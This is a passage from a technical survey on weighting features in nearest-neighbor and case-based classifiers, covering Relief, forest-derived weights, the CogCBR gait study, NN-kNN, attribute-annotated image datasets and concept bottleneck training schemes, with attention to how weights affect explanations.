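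1. Pick a stored case. Find its *nearest hit*, the closest other case with the same label, and its *nearest miss*, the closest case with a different label.
2. Lower the weight of each feature on which the case differs from the hit.
3. Raise the weight of each feature on which it differs from the miss.
4. Repeat with other stored cases and average the changes.

As *Toward better feature weighting algorithms* (2015) explains, the resulting weight approximates a difference between two probabilities:

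$$W_i\approx P(\text{differs on } i\mid\text{nearest miss})-P(\text{differs on } i\mid\text{nearest hit})$$

For each of the eight birds, the nearest hit differs only in its feet, and the nearest miss differs only in its belly or only in its beak. If we split ties evenly, webbed feet get a weight of 0 − 1 = −1, and the other two concepts get 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 each. An inspectable distance can't use a negative weight, so we set the weight on feet to zero. Each bird's closest neighbor is then the one that differs only in its feet, which belongs to the right species. With equal weights, three birds would tie for closest, and two of them would belong to the wrong species.

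Most people now use a variant called ReliefF, which averages over several hits and misses. According to *Relief-Based Feature Selection* (2017), the usual number is 10 of each. Both versions search for neighbors before estimating which features matter. For example, the implementation that *SelectArena* (2026) describes adds up the rescaled differences with equal weights during the search. If we added 50 irrelevant concepts to the three above, the hits and misses would be close to random, and Relief would have trouble detecting the combination of belly and beak.

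Relief also gives low weights to rare concepts, even ones that identify a species perfectly. If only 1% of birds have a concept, a bird and its nearest miss will normally differ on it at most about 2% of the time, so the concept's weight can't be much above 0.02. A rare concept already adds little to the average distance, and a low Relief weight reduces its influence further.

### Scores from another model and training on errors

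Another option is to train a different classifier, such as a random forest, and use its importance scores as weights. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, and each tree repeatedly splits the cases on one feature at a time. A feature usually scores highly if splits on it separate the labels well. Because later splits depend on earlier ones, the scores can reflect combinations of features. But a tree only uses whether a value is above or below a threshold, while a distance also depends on how far apart two values are, so a feature can be very useful to the forest but less useful in the distance.

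The most direct method is to choose the weights that make the neighbor vote most accurate. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes doing this by predicting each stored case from all the others and looking for weights that minimize the error. Small changes to the weights often leave every vote unchanged, so the error gives little indication of which way to adjust them. One solution is a genetic algorithm, which keeps many candidate sets of weights, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats.

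Yin, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *A clinical decision support system for the diagnosis of probable migraine*, used a genetic algorithm to learn feature weights that help distinguish migraine from tension-type headache. Their system stored 676 cases, each described by 74 symptoms and circumstances selected by a three-member panel, and classified a new case by a vote among the three most similar stored cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case from one class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen case from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On 222 further cases, the AUC was 0.983 with the learned weights and 0.799 with equal weights.

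Yin and colleagues considered most of the weights consistent with specialists' experience. Nausea, a recognized sign of migraine, got a weight of 0.954. However, the date the headaches began got 1, more than nausea or vomiting. The date may stand in for how long a patient has had headaches, but we can't tell from the weight alone. The 20 largest weights range only from 0.839 to 1, so those features count nearly as much as they would with equal weights. Most of the improvement probably came from lower weights on the other 54 features.

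Learned weights have helped with image measurements too. In *Automatic weighing attribute to retrieve similar lung cancer nodules*, de Lucena, Ferreira Junior and colleagues (2016) repeatedly adjusted the weights on 48 measurements of texture and margin sharpness according to which nodules the system retrieved. This raised precision by 17.3% on average compared with an unweighted distance. The measurements have names, but most people could not tell from a name like "inverse difference moment" how two nodules are alike.

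### Screening for Parkinson's disease by gait

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CogCBR*, use a neighbor vote to screen for Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. Their main dataset has 115 people, 66 with the disease and 49 without, who walked with pressure sensors in their shoes. The classifier has four stages:

1. Compute 41 named features for each person, such as walking speed, stride regularity and the share of time with both feet on the ground. Standardize them so that a difference of 1 means one standard deviation.
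2. Keep the 18 features with the highest mutual information. Walking speed ranks first.
3. Train a random forest of 100 trees and use its importance scores as global weights.
4. Find the seven nearest people by weighted straight-line distance and let them vote, with closer people counting more.

The AUC was 0.861 in tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. This is slightly optimistic because Liu and colleagues chose the number of features and neighbors that did best on those same test sets. They therefore also ran a nested version, which made these choices using only the training data and gave an AUC of 0.842. Gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, reached 0.836 after similar tuning. The gap of 0.006 is little evidence of a real difference, since results varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 0.093.

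The table compares the nested result with two harder tests. The second cohort has 55 people, 39 of whom have Parkinson's, Huntington's disease or ALS. Its data include only nine features, all about stride timing.

| Test | CogCBR | Best other method | Plain neighbor vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort, nested | 0.842 | 0.836 (gradient boosting) | 0.731 |
| Second cohort, nested | 0.835 | 0.913 (random forest) | 0.883 |
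| Train on first, test on second | 0.737 | 0.832 (logistic regression) | 0.752 |

CogCBR clearly beats a plain neighbor vote on the first cohort but does no better on the second. This may be because selection and weighting help most when there are many weak features to suppress, and the second cohort has few features. With only 55 people, though, the difference could be chance. The third test is harder because the diseases and the type of recording both change between training and testing. Weights learned on one group of patients may not suit another.

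Liu and colleagues also compared five distances on the first cohort, each with the same 18 features and seven neighbors. The forest-weighted distance had an AUC of 0.861, cosine distance 0.813, the sum of absolute differences 0.805 and unweighted straight-line distance 0.785. Neighborhood components analysis (NCA), which learns its distance from the data, had the lowest AUC, 0.766. The comparison somewhat favors the forest weights, because 18 features and seven neighbors were the settings that worked best with them.

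NCA's poor result seems to conflict with the survey's preference for performance methods. By the survey's definition, the forest weights are preset, because the forest is trained without feedback on whether the neighbor vote was right. But NCA normally learns a full matrix that mixes the features, which with 18 features means fitting 324 numbers to about 103 training cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, which seems plausible. Training only 18 separate weights on the vote's errors might have worked much better.

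### An explanation that doesn't match the distance

For each neighbor, CogCBR lists the three features with the largest values of $w_i|q_i-c_i|$. But the distance adds up $w_i(q_i-c_i)^2$, and the two can rank features differently. Here is an invented example with four features, where the differences are in standard deviations:

| Feature | Weight | Difference | $w\lvert q-c\rvert$ | $w(q-c)^2$ |
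|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Stride regularity | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| Time on both feet | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| Skewness of total force | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.050 | 0.125 |

The explanation would list walking speed first and leave out force skewness, even though force skewness accounts for half of the squared distance and walking speed contributes the least of the four features. Squaring multiplies each feature's contribution by the difference once more, so a large difference increases the contribution more than a large weight does. Ranking the features by $w_i(q_i-c_i)^2$ corrects the explanation.

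A corrected ranking would still need careful wording. Liu and colleagues say the listed features contribute most to the similarity, but a large value means that the two people differ on that feature, as with bird A's webbed feet.

The named features still help people spot errors. CogCBR gave one healthy person a 90% probability of Parkinson's because six of the seven neighbors had the disease. This person walked at a normal speed but had a stride regularity of only 0.10 and apparently never had both feet on the ground at once. Liu and colleagues suspect a faulty recording, and anyone who knows how people walk could suspect the same from these values.

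### Global and local weights

CogCBR uses the same weights for everyone, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the important features may differ between diseases. Local weights allow for this. *Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997) describes query-based distances, in which the weights depend on the query, and point-based distances, in which each stored case has its own weights.

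This difference affects explanations. Query-based weights are the same for every stored case in a given vote, so when we subtract one case's distance from another's, the features on which the two cases agree cancel out. Point-based weights can differ between the two cases, so those features no longer cancel. Suppose bird A differs from the query only in its feet and stores a weight of 3 on feet. Bird C differs in its feet and belly but stores a weight of 0.5 on each. A is then at distance 3 and C at distance 1, so C is nearer even though it has the same mismatch as A and another one. Each distance still splits exactly by concept, but a reader has to compare the birds' weights as well as their features.

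Local weights also increase the risk of overfitting. Prinn notes that they are sensitive to noisy training data, and the weights learned for a mislabeled bird could make it match queries that it should not. A compromise is to share weights within groups. *Examining Locally Varying Weights for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (1997) presents a method with one set of weights per class, along with variants that range from global to fully local.

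### NN-kNN

Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, build a different compromise into a classifier called NN-kNN. It learns a few global sets of weights, and each stored case mixes them in its own proportions. If $G_{mj}$ is the weight on feature $j$ in set $m$, and $a_{cm}$ is the coefficient of case $c$ for that set, the case's own weight on the feature is

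$$w_{cj}=\sum_m a_{cm}\,G_{mj}$$

For example, if one set weights only belly color, (1, 0, 0), and another weights only feet, (0, 0, 1), a stored bird with coefficients 2 and 1 has weights (2, 0, 1). With 1,797 stored cases and 64 features, giving each case its own weights would require 115,008 parameters, while four shared sets and four coefficients per case require 7,444. Ye and colleagues also pass the sets through a function that keeps their values positive or close to zero, so that a larger difference in a feature should not make a case count as closer. But the formula doesn't restrict the coefficients, so a negative one could undo this.

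NN-kNN replaces the fixed number of neighbors with a smooth cutoff. Each stored case has a learned range $b_c$, and its activation is

$$\text{activation}(c)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{8}{B}\Big(b_c-\sum_j w_{cj}\delta_j\Big)-4\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $B$ is the starting value of every range, which Ye and colleagues set to the average unweighted distance from a case to its $k$-th nearest neighbor. If $b_c=B$, a case at distance 0 has an activation of about 0.98, one at distance $B/2$ has 0.5, and one at distance $B$ has about 0.02. The classifier multiplies each activation by a learned case weight, adds the results for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Because the activation changes gradually, gradient descent can train the feature weights, ranges and case weights together. This method generalizes neighbor voting, since two cases at the same distance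 can have different influence.

Ye and colleagues tested NN-kNN on two artificial datasets whose relevant features they knew. Each point has two features, $x$ and $y$, and the classes alternate in stripes. In Zebra (a), only $x$ matters. In Zebra (b), $x$ matters when it is below 100 and $y$ matters otherwise, so no single set of weights is right everywhere. The table gives the accuracies, along with results on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. The earlier version of NN-kNN had either one set of weights for all cases or a separate set for each, and its column shows the more accurate of the two.

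| Dataset | *k* | One weight set | Four weight sets | Earlier NN-kNN | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (a) | 1 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| Zebra (a) | 5 | 80.0% | 98.2% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| Zebra (b) | 1 | 76.4% | 92.3% | 96.8% | 67.3% |
| Zebra (b) | 5 | 71.8% | 93.2% | 96.8% | 67.3% |
| Breast cancer | 5 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 95.1% |

On Zebra (b), four sets of feature weights did much better than one, as expected. With two or more sets, NN-kNN learned one that ignores $x$ and another that ignores $y$. Ye and colleagues had built this structure into the data, so the learned weights could be checked against a known answer, which is rarely possible.

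On Zebra (a), a single set of weights that ignores $y$ would be ideal, but with *k* = 5 four sets still did much better than one. The extra sets probably made training easier. If so, weights that vary between cases don't prove that the relevant features vary too. On the breast cancer data, four sets gave no advantage. All of the NN-kNN accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues used test accuracy to decide when to stop training and reported the best values of *k*.

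### Weights on unnamed features

For images, Ye and colleagues put a small convolutional network in front of NN-kNN and used the 128 numbers from its second-to-last layer as features. They tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains images of house-number digits. They used one global set of feature weights and, to save computation, compared each query with only a sample of the stored cases.

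| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| NN-kNN and network trained together, 500 cases sampled | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| The same with 2,000 cases sampled | 67.5% | 84.1% |
| Plain neighbor vote on a trained network's features | 64.7% | 86.9% |
| NN-kNN on a trained network's features | 58.5% | 75.0% |
| Plain neighbor vote without a network | 33.9% | 46.9% |

The network has only two convolutional layers, and much larger networks do far better on CIFAR-10, so the results in the table are best compared with each other. When NN-kNN is trained together with its network, it is nearly as accurate as the network alone, so voting by cases reduces accuracy only slightly here.

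The weights explain very little because they apply to unnamed embedding coordinates. Even the size of a weight is partly arbitrary, because the network could double one coordinate for every image while NN-kNN halved its weight, and all the distances would stay the same. Ye and colleagues explain predictions by showing the most strongly activated images, which are the cases that produced the result.

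NN-kNN could also run on named concept scores, but these experiments don't show how accurate it would be. The closest test used a network that had already finished training, because a concept extractor's scores may also be fixed in advance. In that test, NN-kNN did worse than a plain neighbor vote on the same features. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, to features that weren't trained for comparing cases, and to NN-kNN using only 500 cases per query while the plain vote used them all.

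### What a learned weight means

A learned weight can be hard to interpret if features overlap, even when every feature has a name. CogCBR's original 41 features include stance percentage and swing percentage, the shares of each step cycle that a foot spends on and off the ground. By the usual definitions these add up to 100%, so after standardization two people always differ by the same amount on both. The two weights therefore affect the distance only through their sum, so weights of 0.08 and 0 give the same neighbors and votes as weights of 0.04 and 0.04.

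The explanations would differ. Suppose two people differ by one standard deviation on both stance and swing percentage, and a third feature contributes 0.06 to the squared distance. If stance has a weight of 0.08 and swing has a weight of 0, stance contributes 0.08 and ranks first in the explanation. If each has a weight of 0.04, the third feature ranks first, even though the two step-timing features together still contribute 0.08.

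The method used to set the weights determines how it treats such a pair:

- Mutual information gives both features the same score, because each tells us as much about the label as the other. It therefore can't identify one of them as redundant.
- Relief also gives exact duplicates equal weights, so the distance counts the difference twice. *Review and Evaluation of Feature Selection Algorithms in Synthetic Problems* (2011) notes that Relief is good at finding irrelevant features but poor at telling redundant ones apart.
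- A random forest tends to divide the credit between them, since each split uses only one. This keeps their combined weight reasonable but makes each look less important than it is.
- Training on classification error has no reason to prefer one division over another, so the result depends on the starting point and other details of the training.

A low weight is weak evidence that a feature is unrelated to the disease, because another feature may carry the same information. If two features are exact duplicates, an explanation should report their combined contribution under one name. There is no exact rule for features that overlap only partly, but reporting a total for each group of related features would usually be more stable than reporting each feature separately. Retraining on different subsets of the data would show which weights we can rely on.

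Weights that belong to a single case are even harder to interpret. In NN-kNN, a stored case can respond to more queries if its feature weights fall or its range grows, so a low weight on stride regularity may partly reflect how widely the case applies. The shared sets also aren't unique. The weights (2, 0, 1) came from the sets (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) with coefficients 2 and 1, but they could equally come from (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) with coefficients 1 and 1. It is therefore better to interpret a case's final weights than the sets behind them.

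Local weights would be easier to understand if each set applied to a group that people already recognize. Liu and colleagues suggest weights for each type of neurodegenerative disease, and a neurologist could judge whether stride variability should count for more in Huntington's than in Parkinson's. But a new patient's disease is unknown, so the distance to each stored case would have to use the weights for that case's disease. An explanation that cites a Huntington's case and a Parkinson's case would then have to show both sets of weights.

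## Attributes annotated by people

CogCBR could compute its features from pressure sensors. For photographs, the most direct way to get named features is to have people record them. Much of the research on named concepts in images relies on two collections of animal photographs with such attributes, one of which has two versions.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Attributes | Each value describes |
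|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 30,475 | 50 animals | 85 | A whole class |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | The same 50 | The same 85 | A whole class |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 11,788 | 200 species | 312 | A single image |

Both versions of Animals with Attributes use the same table, which has a row for each animal and a column for each attribute. ISTA (2017), the Austrian institute that publishes the second version, traces the table to 1991 work by the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues. The photographs in the second version date from 2016, so the people who filled in the table never saw them. They recorded general knowledge about the animals, including traits that a photograph can't show, such as being nocturnal or smelly.

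Caltech lists 312 yes/no attributes for each image in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They fall into 28 groups, such as belly color, which has 15 options. According to the dataset's readme file, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, provided the labels. They labeled individual photographs, so two birds of the same species can have different attributes.

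### When the attributes give away the class

A class-level table can make neighbor voting look much easier than it is. Suppose we store one photograph of each of the 50 animals and want to classify a new photograph of a zebra. To get the new photograph's attributes from the table, we have to look up the zebra row, which requires already knowing that the animal is a zebra. The stored zebra has the same row, so it is at distance 0, and every other animal is farther away as long as no two rows are identical. The accuracy is therefore 100% regardless of what the photographs show.

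The attributes act as a code for the class, and a meaningless code would work too. Six yes/no attributes have 64 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 50 animals its own. If we filled in all 85 columns by tossing coins, two animals would differ on about 42 attributes on average, and the neighbor vote would almost certainly be perfect again. High accuracy with class-level attributes is therefore no evidence that stripes and hooves capture what makes animals alike. Repeating an experiment with random codes would show how much of the accuracy depends on what the attributes mean.

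Class-level attributes also make the neighbors less useful as an explanation. All stored zebras have the same attribute values, so they are equally far from any query and the choice of which to show is arbitrary. The vote amounts to comparing the query with one list of values per class, and the user no longer learns which past case resembles the new one.

The same problem arises with the birds when a majority vote within each species replaces the image labels, as in Koh and colleagues' experiments. The vote also erases real differences between individual birds. If most photographs of a species show brightly colored males, the females are labeled with the males' colors too.

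Class-level tables make more sense for zero-shot learning, the main use of Animals with Attributes in research. The system has to recognize an animal from its row in the table without having seen labeled photographs of it. It has to get the query's attributes from the image, which removes the circularity. ISTA lists an accuracy of 46.1% on the second version of the dataset for direct attribute prediction, a method that predicts each attribute and finds the animal whose row fits best. This method isn't a neighbor vote, but the contrast with 100% suggests that much of the difficulty lies in getting the attributes from the image.

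ISTA reports a higher figure for the same method, 58.7%, on an older set of test animals. The image features for these tests came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that includes some of the same animals. ISTA therefore advises using only the newer test animals, though these may also be harder to recognize. Caltech similarly warns that some of its test photographs of birds may be in ImageNet.

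### Annotator errors and hidden features

Labeling each image separately avoids the circularity, at least if annotators record only what they see, not what they know about the species. But it introduces errors, and many small errors can hide a real difference between species. Suppose workers get each of the 312 bird attributes wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. Two birds with identical true attributes will then differ on about 18% of the recorded ones, or 56 attributes. Two birds from species that truly differ on 10 attributes will differ on about 63. This gap is small compared with the random variation, so a bird of the wrong species will look closer than one of the right species about one time in five.

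Taking a majority vote over the roughly 59 photographs of each species would remove nearly all of these errors, but it would give every photograph of a species the same attributes, so they would only encode the species. Having several people label each photograph would reduce the noise without this side effect, but it would cost more. Better annotators would help too. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) found that citizen scientists, volunteers who know birds well, were significantly more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers and cost nothing. Even experts would sometimes disagree, because there is no exact boundary between a buff belly and a yellow one.

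An attribute may also be impossible to see. The bird dataset records how certain each worker was, and one of the options is "not visible". If we ignore that option and treat every belly color as absent when the belly is hidden, the distances become misleading. A query with a yellow belly differs from a bird with a white belly on two attributes, "yellow" and "white", but from a bird with a hidden belly on only one, "yellow", so the bird with the hidden belly counts as the better match.

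We can fix this by skipping any attribute that is hidden in either photograph and dividing the distance by the total weight of the remaining attributes. We can still see how much each attribute adds to the distance, but it is harder to explain why one stored bird is nearer than another, because the two distances may cover different attributes. The problem is harder to notice with class-level values, because a zebra standing in tall grass still gets "hooves", so two photographs can match on hooves that neither shows.

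### Adding numbers without names

Even perfect annotations can't separate two classes that the vocabulary describes identically. Researchers therefore began combining named attributes with unnamed numerical features. The early studies used image features and networks that are now far out of date, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but their methods for constructing the distance are still relevant.

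Douze, Ramisa and Schmid (2011), in *Combining attributes and Fisher vectors for efficient image retrieval*, searched for similar images rather than assigning labels. They described each image with 2,659 scores, one for each term in a vocabulary that ranged from "warplane" to "temporal thing", and with a Fisher vector, a list of 4,096 unnamed numbers that summarize small patches of the image. Douze and colleagues call the scores attributes, but they are predicted concepts rather than human annotations. They came from classifiers trained on the top 150 results of a web image search for each term, with no manual cleaning.

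One test used 1,491 holiday photographs, 500 of them as queries. It measured mean average precision, which is 100 if every relevant photograph ranks above every irrelevant one.

| Distance based on | Numbers per image | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Named scores | 2,659 | 55.0 |
| Fisher vector | 4,096 | 59.5 |
| Both, equally weighted | 6,755 | 64.5 |
| Both, with a weight of 2.3 on the Fisher vector | 6,755 | 69.9 |

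Combining the two descriptions worked better than using either alone, but the best combination relied mostly on the unnamed part. Douze and colleagues had rescaled the two parts to similar average sizes before weighting them, so at least about 70% of a typical squared distance came from numbers with no human-readable meaning.

A second test used 67,585 web images. On average, 14.6% of the first ten results were correct with the named scores, 15.2% with the Fisher vector and 18.7% with both. Using the words around each image on its web page alone gave 47.1%, and combining all three gave 58.2%.

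Some of the named scores did not mean much either. For images found by searching for "Mont Blanc", the three highest-scoring terms were sensible: glacier, snow skier and mountain. For "dolphin" they were warplane, submarine and rowboat, presumably because the classifiers had learned to respond to smooth gray shapes and blue backgrounds. Explaining that two dolphin images are similar because both score high on "warplane" would accurately describe how the distance was computed, but it would not help a reader.

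The experiments also tested a way to shorten the descriptions without losing the names. Principal component analysis, a standard method, combines the original numbers into a smaller set of new ones, which no longer have names. Using it to reduce both descriptions to 256 numbers each gave a score of 68.2. Using it only on the Fisher vector, and keeping 256 named scores chosen at random, gave 67.9, just 0.3 points lower.

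### Learning only what the attributes miss

A more efficient approach is to keep the attributes and learn extra dimensions only where the attributes fail to separate the classes. *Augmented Attribute Representations* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2012) illustrates this with a zebra, a white tiger and an elephant described by five attributes: black, gray, white, stripes and carnivore. The zebra and the tiger differ only on "carnivore", so a single wrong value can make them indistinguishable. The elephant differs from each of the others on at least four attributes, so it doesn't need extra dimensions.

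Their method gives image $i$ a list of attributes $a_i$ and a list of learned numbers $b_i$, each between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two images is the sum of a named part and an unnamed part:

$$d^2(i,j)=\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2+\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the learned numbers in two ways. First, the attributes and the learned numbers together should be enough to reconstruct the original image features, which encourages the learned numbers to capture whatever the attributes leave out. Second, if the training labels are available, images of the same class should be close together and images of different classes far apart. For the second goal, training minimizes

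$$\sum_{i\sim j} d^2(i,j)+\sum_{i\sim j,\;i\not\sim k}\max\{0,\;C+d^2(i,j)-d^2(i,k)\}$$

where $i\sim j$ means that two images belong to the same class and $i\not\sim k$ means that they don't. The second sum is zero once every image $k$ of another class is farther from $i$ than $j$ is by at least the margin $C$. This is the objective of large-margin nearest-neighbor learning, which aims directly at making the neighbor vote correct. In the example, the margin is 3. "Carnivore" adds 1 to the squared distance between the zebra and the tiger, so the learned numbers have to add the other 2, and two-thirds of the distance has no name.

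Sharmanska and colleagues tested the method on the first version of Animals with Attributes:

1. They trained a predictor for each of the 85 attributes on 24,295 images of 40 animals.
2. For the other 10 animals, they took between 2 and 30 labeled images of each and learned 10, 20, 50 or 85 extra dimensions.
3. They classified 1,500 test images by a vote among the three nearest neighbors, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

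When training did not use the labels, classification with the extended description was always at least as accurate as with the predicted attributes alone. Ten extra dimensions made almost no difference, while 50 clearly helped. Using the labels improved accuracy further in most cases and could help even with few dimensions. The gain sometimes disappeared, however, because the method was sensitive to how the two goals were balanced. The image features were weak by current standards. Sharmanska and colleagues cite an earlier neighbor vote on the same features that reached only 11.7% with straight-line distance and 16.4% with the sum of absolute differences.

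They also tried using the true class-level attributes during training. Here, more labeled images did not improve classification by attributes alone, because every new image of an animal had the same attributes as the stored images of that animal.

### Varying the quality of the attributes

Both of these studies predicted the named values from images, whereas Wilkerson, Leake and Crandall (2021), in *On Combining Knowledge-Engineered and Network-Extracted Features for Retrieval*, started from human descriptions and asked how good those descriptions need to be. They compared case retrieval using features engineered by people, features extracted by a convolutional neural network, and both together.

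*DL-CBR Hybridization for Feature Generation and Similarity Assessment* (Wilkerson, 2022) describes tests in which each image from a zero-shot dataset became one case. The engineered features were the same for every image in a class and would have revealed the class, so the researchers altered them at random, by larger amounts in some tests than in others.

Combining engineered features with network features could beat using either set alone, but the gain depended on the reliability of the engineered features and the number of network features. In *Exploring Deep Learning-Based Feature Extraction for Case-Based Reasoning Retrieval* (2023), Wilkerson adds that the benefit is largest when the engineered features are useful but incomplete. This makes sense because network features can't improve on perfect engineered features, and very poor engineered features add mostly noise. Standard methods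 for learning feature weights worked poorly with the large number of network features.

Random changes are probably an easy test, however. Suppose each of 85 yes/no attributes has a 20% chance of flipping in each case. Two cases from the same class will differ on about 27 attributes, and two cases from classes that differ on 30 will differ on about 38, so the altered attributes still contain a lot of information about the class. Real gaps in a description are often systematic. If nobody thought to include an attribute that separates wolves from some breeds of dog, it will be missing from every case, and the errors won't average out.

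### Network features in 2025

The same group at Indiana University has since switched to using only network features. Its recent experiments use the labeled photographs in Animals with Attributes 2 but ignore the 85 attributes. In 2024, the group reported in *Extracting Indexing Features for CBR from Deep Neural Networks* that pretraining the network on other images improved the features, and that a neighbor-based classifier using them was more accurate than comparable networks.

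*Learning Case Features with Proxy-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (Vats, Wilkerson and colleagues, 2025) adds a triplet loss to the usual training objective to train the network for nearest-neighbor classification. The loss compares an image with another of the same class and one of a different class, and penalizes the network unless the image is closer to the one of its own class than to the other by some margin. It applies the idea behind Sharmanska and colleagues' objective to all the features. The classifier then gives each query the label of the closest stored case, measured by the sum of absolute differences.

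| Classifier | Accuracy on 50 animals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 85.9% | 2.4 |
| Closest case, with the 2024 features | 87.4% | 0.5 |
| Closest case, with triplet training | 88.7% | 1.4 |

These results show that comparing cases need not reduce accuracy when the features are good, but they are weaker evidence that it increases accuracy. Vats and colleagues report a very small p-value for the improvement, but their 30 trials were not independent, because they came from only three training runs, each tested on ten groups of images. They also tried three versions of the triplet loss at four strengths. With the version that worked best on the animals, it was unclear whether classifying by the closest case was more accurate than the network trained in the same way. On CIFAR-10, classifying by the closest case was no more accurate than the network.

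*Extracting Features with Deep Learning for Ensemble-Driven Case-Based Classification* presents DEFER, the group's other 2025 system. DEFER trains several networks, each specializing in some of the classes, and finds the closest case separately in each network's 1,024 features. Another network, the discriminator, first narrows the choice to two classes. Each vote is weighted by the distance to the closest case of the other class divided by the distance to the closest case overall. For example, if these distances are 0.9 and 0.6, the vote has a weight of 1.5.

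DEFER was more accurate than both the 2024 system and a network alone at every training size from 512 to 4,096 images. In tests of its parts, accuracy was 64.3% without the discriminator, 77.6% with it, and 82.6% with weighted votes added. Accuracy fell to 73.4% when the discriminator passed on five classes instead of two. Much of the accuracy therefore depends on a network that rules out 48 of the 50 animals, and the neighbors can explain only the choice between the remaining two.

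### What happens to the explanation

Wilkerson's 2022 paper places hybrid systems between the two extremes, easier to interpret than a network but harder than a system with engineered features alone. How much is lost depends on how often the unnamed numbers decide the vote. Suppose a query is compared with a stored zebra and a stored horse, and the squared distances split like this:

| | Attributes | Unnamed dimensions | Total |
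|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to horse | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Distance to zebra | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Difference | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The zebra is nearer overall, but the attributes alone favor the horse. An explanation that listed only the attributes would therefore support "horse", the label the classifier didn't choose. An accurate explanation would need a line such as "other visual features: +4". This would keep the sum exact, but the user still wouldn't know how the query resembles a zebra.

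The number of unnamed dimensions also matters. If a designer combined the 85 attributes with DEFER's 1,024 features and weighted them all equally, fewer than 8% of the terms in the distance would have names. In Sharmanska and colleagues' design, each learned number lies between 0 and 1, so ten of them can change the difference between two squared distances by at most 10. If one stored case is closer than another by more than 10 in squared distance on the attributes alone, the learned numbers can't reverse their order. With 85 learned numbers, the limit rises to 85, the most that 85 yes/no attributes can contribute in total, so it guarantees almost nothing.

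A designer can also run the vote twice, with and without the unnamed dimensions. If the label stays the same, the named attributes are enough to justify it, although the neighbors may differ. If the label changes, the system can warn the user that the named attributes do not account for the decision. The share of queries that trigger this warning would measure the loss of readability more directly than a count of dimensions.

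## Predicted concepts as coordinates

If a photograph has no annotations, a concept extractor has to predict its concept values. Koh and colleagues build an extractor from an ordinary image classifier by resizing one layer to have one output per concept, then training each output to match the annotations. With 112 of the Caltech bird attributes, the extractor got about 3% of the values wrong.

The classifier then compares the values predicted for the query with those of the stored cases, and the nearest cases vote on the label. The stored values can be the extractor's predictions for the labeled images or the human annotations. Training a concept bottleneck model involves a similar choice.

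### Three training schemes

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the extractor $g$ and the final step $f$ of a concept bottleneck model. Training image $x^{(i)}$ has annotated concepts $c^{(i)}$ and label $y^{(i)}$. The loss $L_C$ penalizes errors on a concept, and $L_Y$ penalizes errors on the label.

*Independent* training fits the two parts separately, and the final step learns from the annotations:

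$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j}L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),c_j^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\big)$$

*Sequential* training fits the extractor in the same way, but the final step then learns from the extractor's predictions:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)}\big)$$

*Joint* training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

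The number $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. A low value lets the predicted concepts differ more from the annotations when that helps predict the label, which is one way extra information can get into the scores.

A plain neighbor vote has no final step to train, but each scheme has a counterpart:

- *Independent:* store the annotations. Suppose the extractor always misses webbed feet under water. A swimming duck then gets a 0 for webbed feet while the stored ducks have a 1, so the error adds to the distance.
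- *Sequential:* store the extractor's predictions. The stored swimming ducks now have a 0 too, so the error cancels. However, an extractor is usually more accurate on images it was trained on, so it is safer to store predictions for images that it hasn't seen.
- *Joint:* train the extractor through the vote. This requires a vote that changes smoothly, like the one in NN-kNN.

The choice can make a large difference when the extractor is unreliable. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained bottleneck models on chest X-rays in all three ways. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 24.5 for independent training, 60.5 for sequential and 88.6 for joint. On Koh and colleagues' bird dataset, independent and sequential training did about equally well. None of these models used a neighbor vote, but comparing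 predicted concepts with stored annotations would create the same mismatch between predicted and true values.

### Probabilities or logits

An extractor first computes an unbounded score for each concept, called a logit, and then converts it into a probability. Distances can differ greatly between the two scales. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are only 0.009 apart, while 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.4 apart, yet the logits differ by about the same amount in both cases (2.3 and 2.2). Koh and colleagues pass the logits to the final step in their sequential and joint classifiers.

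Logits also depend on the length of the embedding. If we ignore a constant, the logit for a concept is

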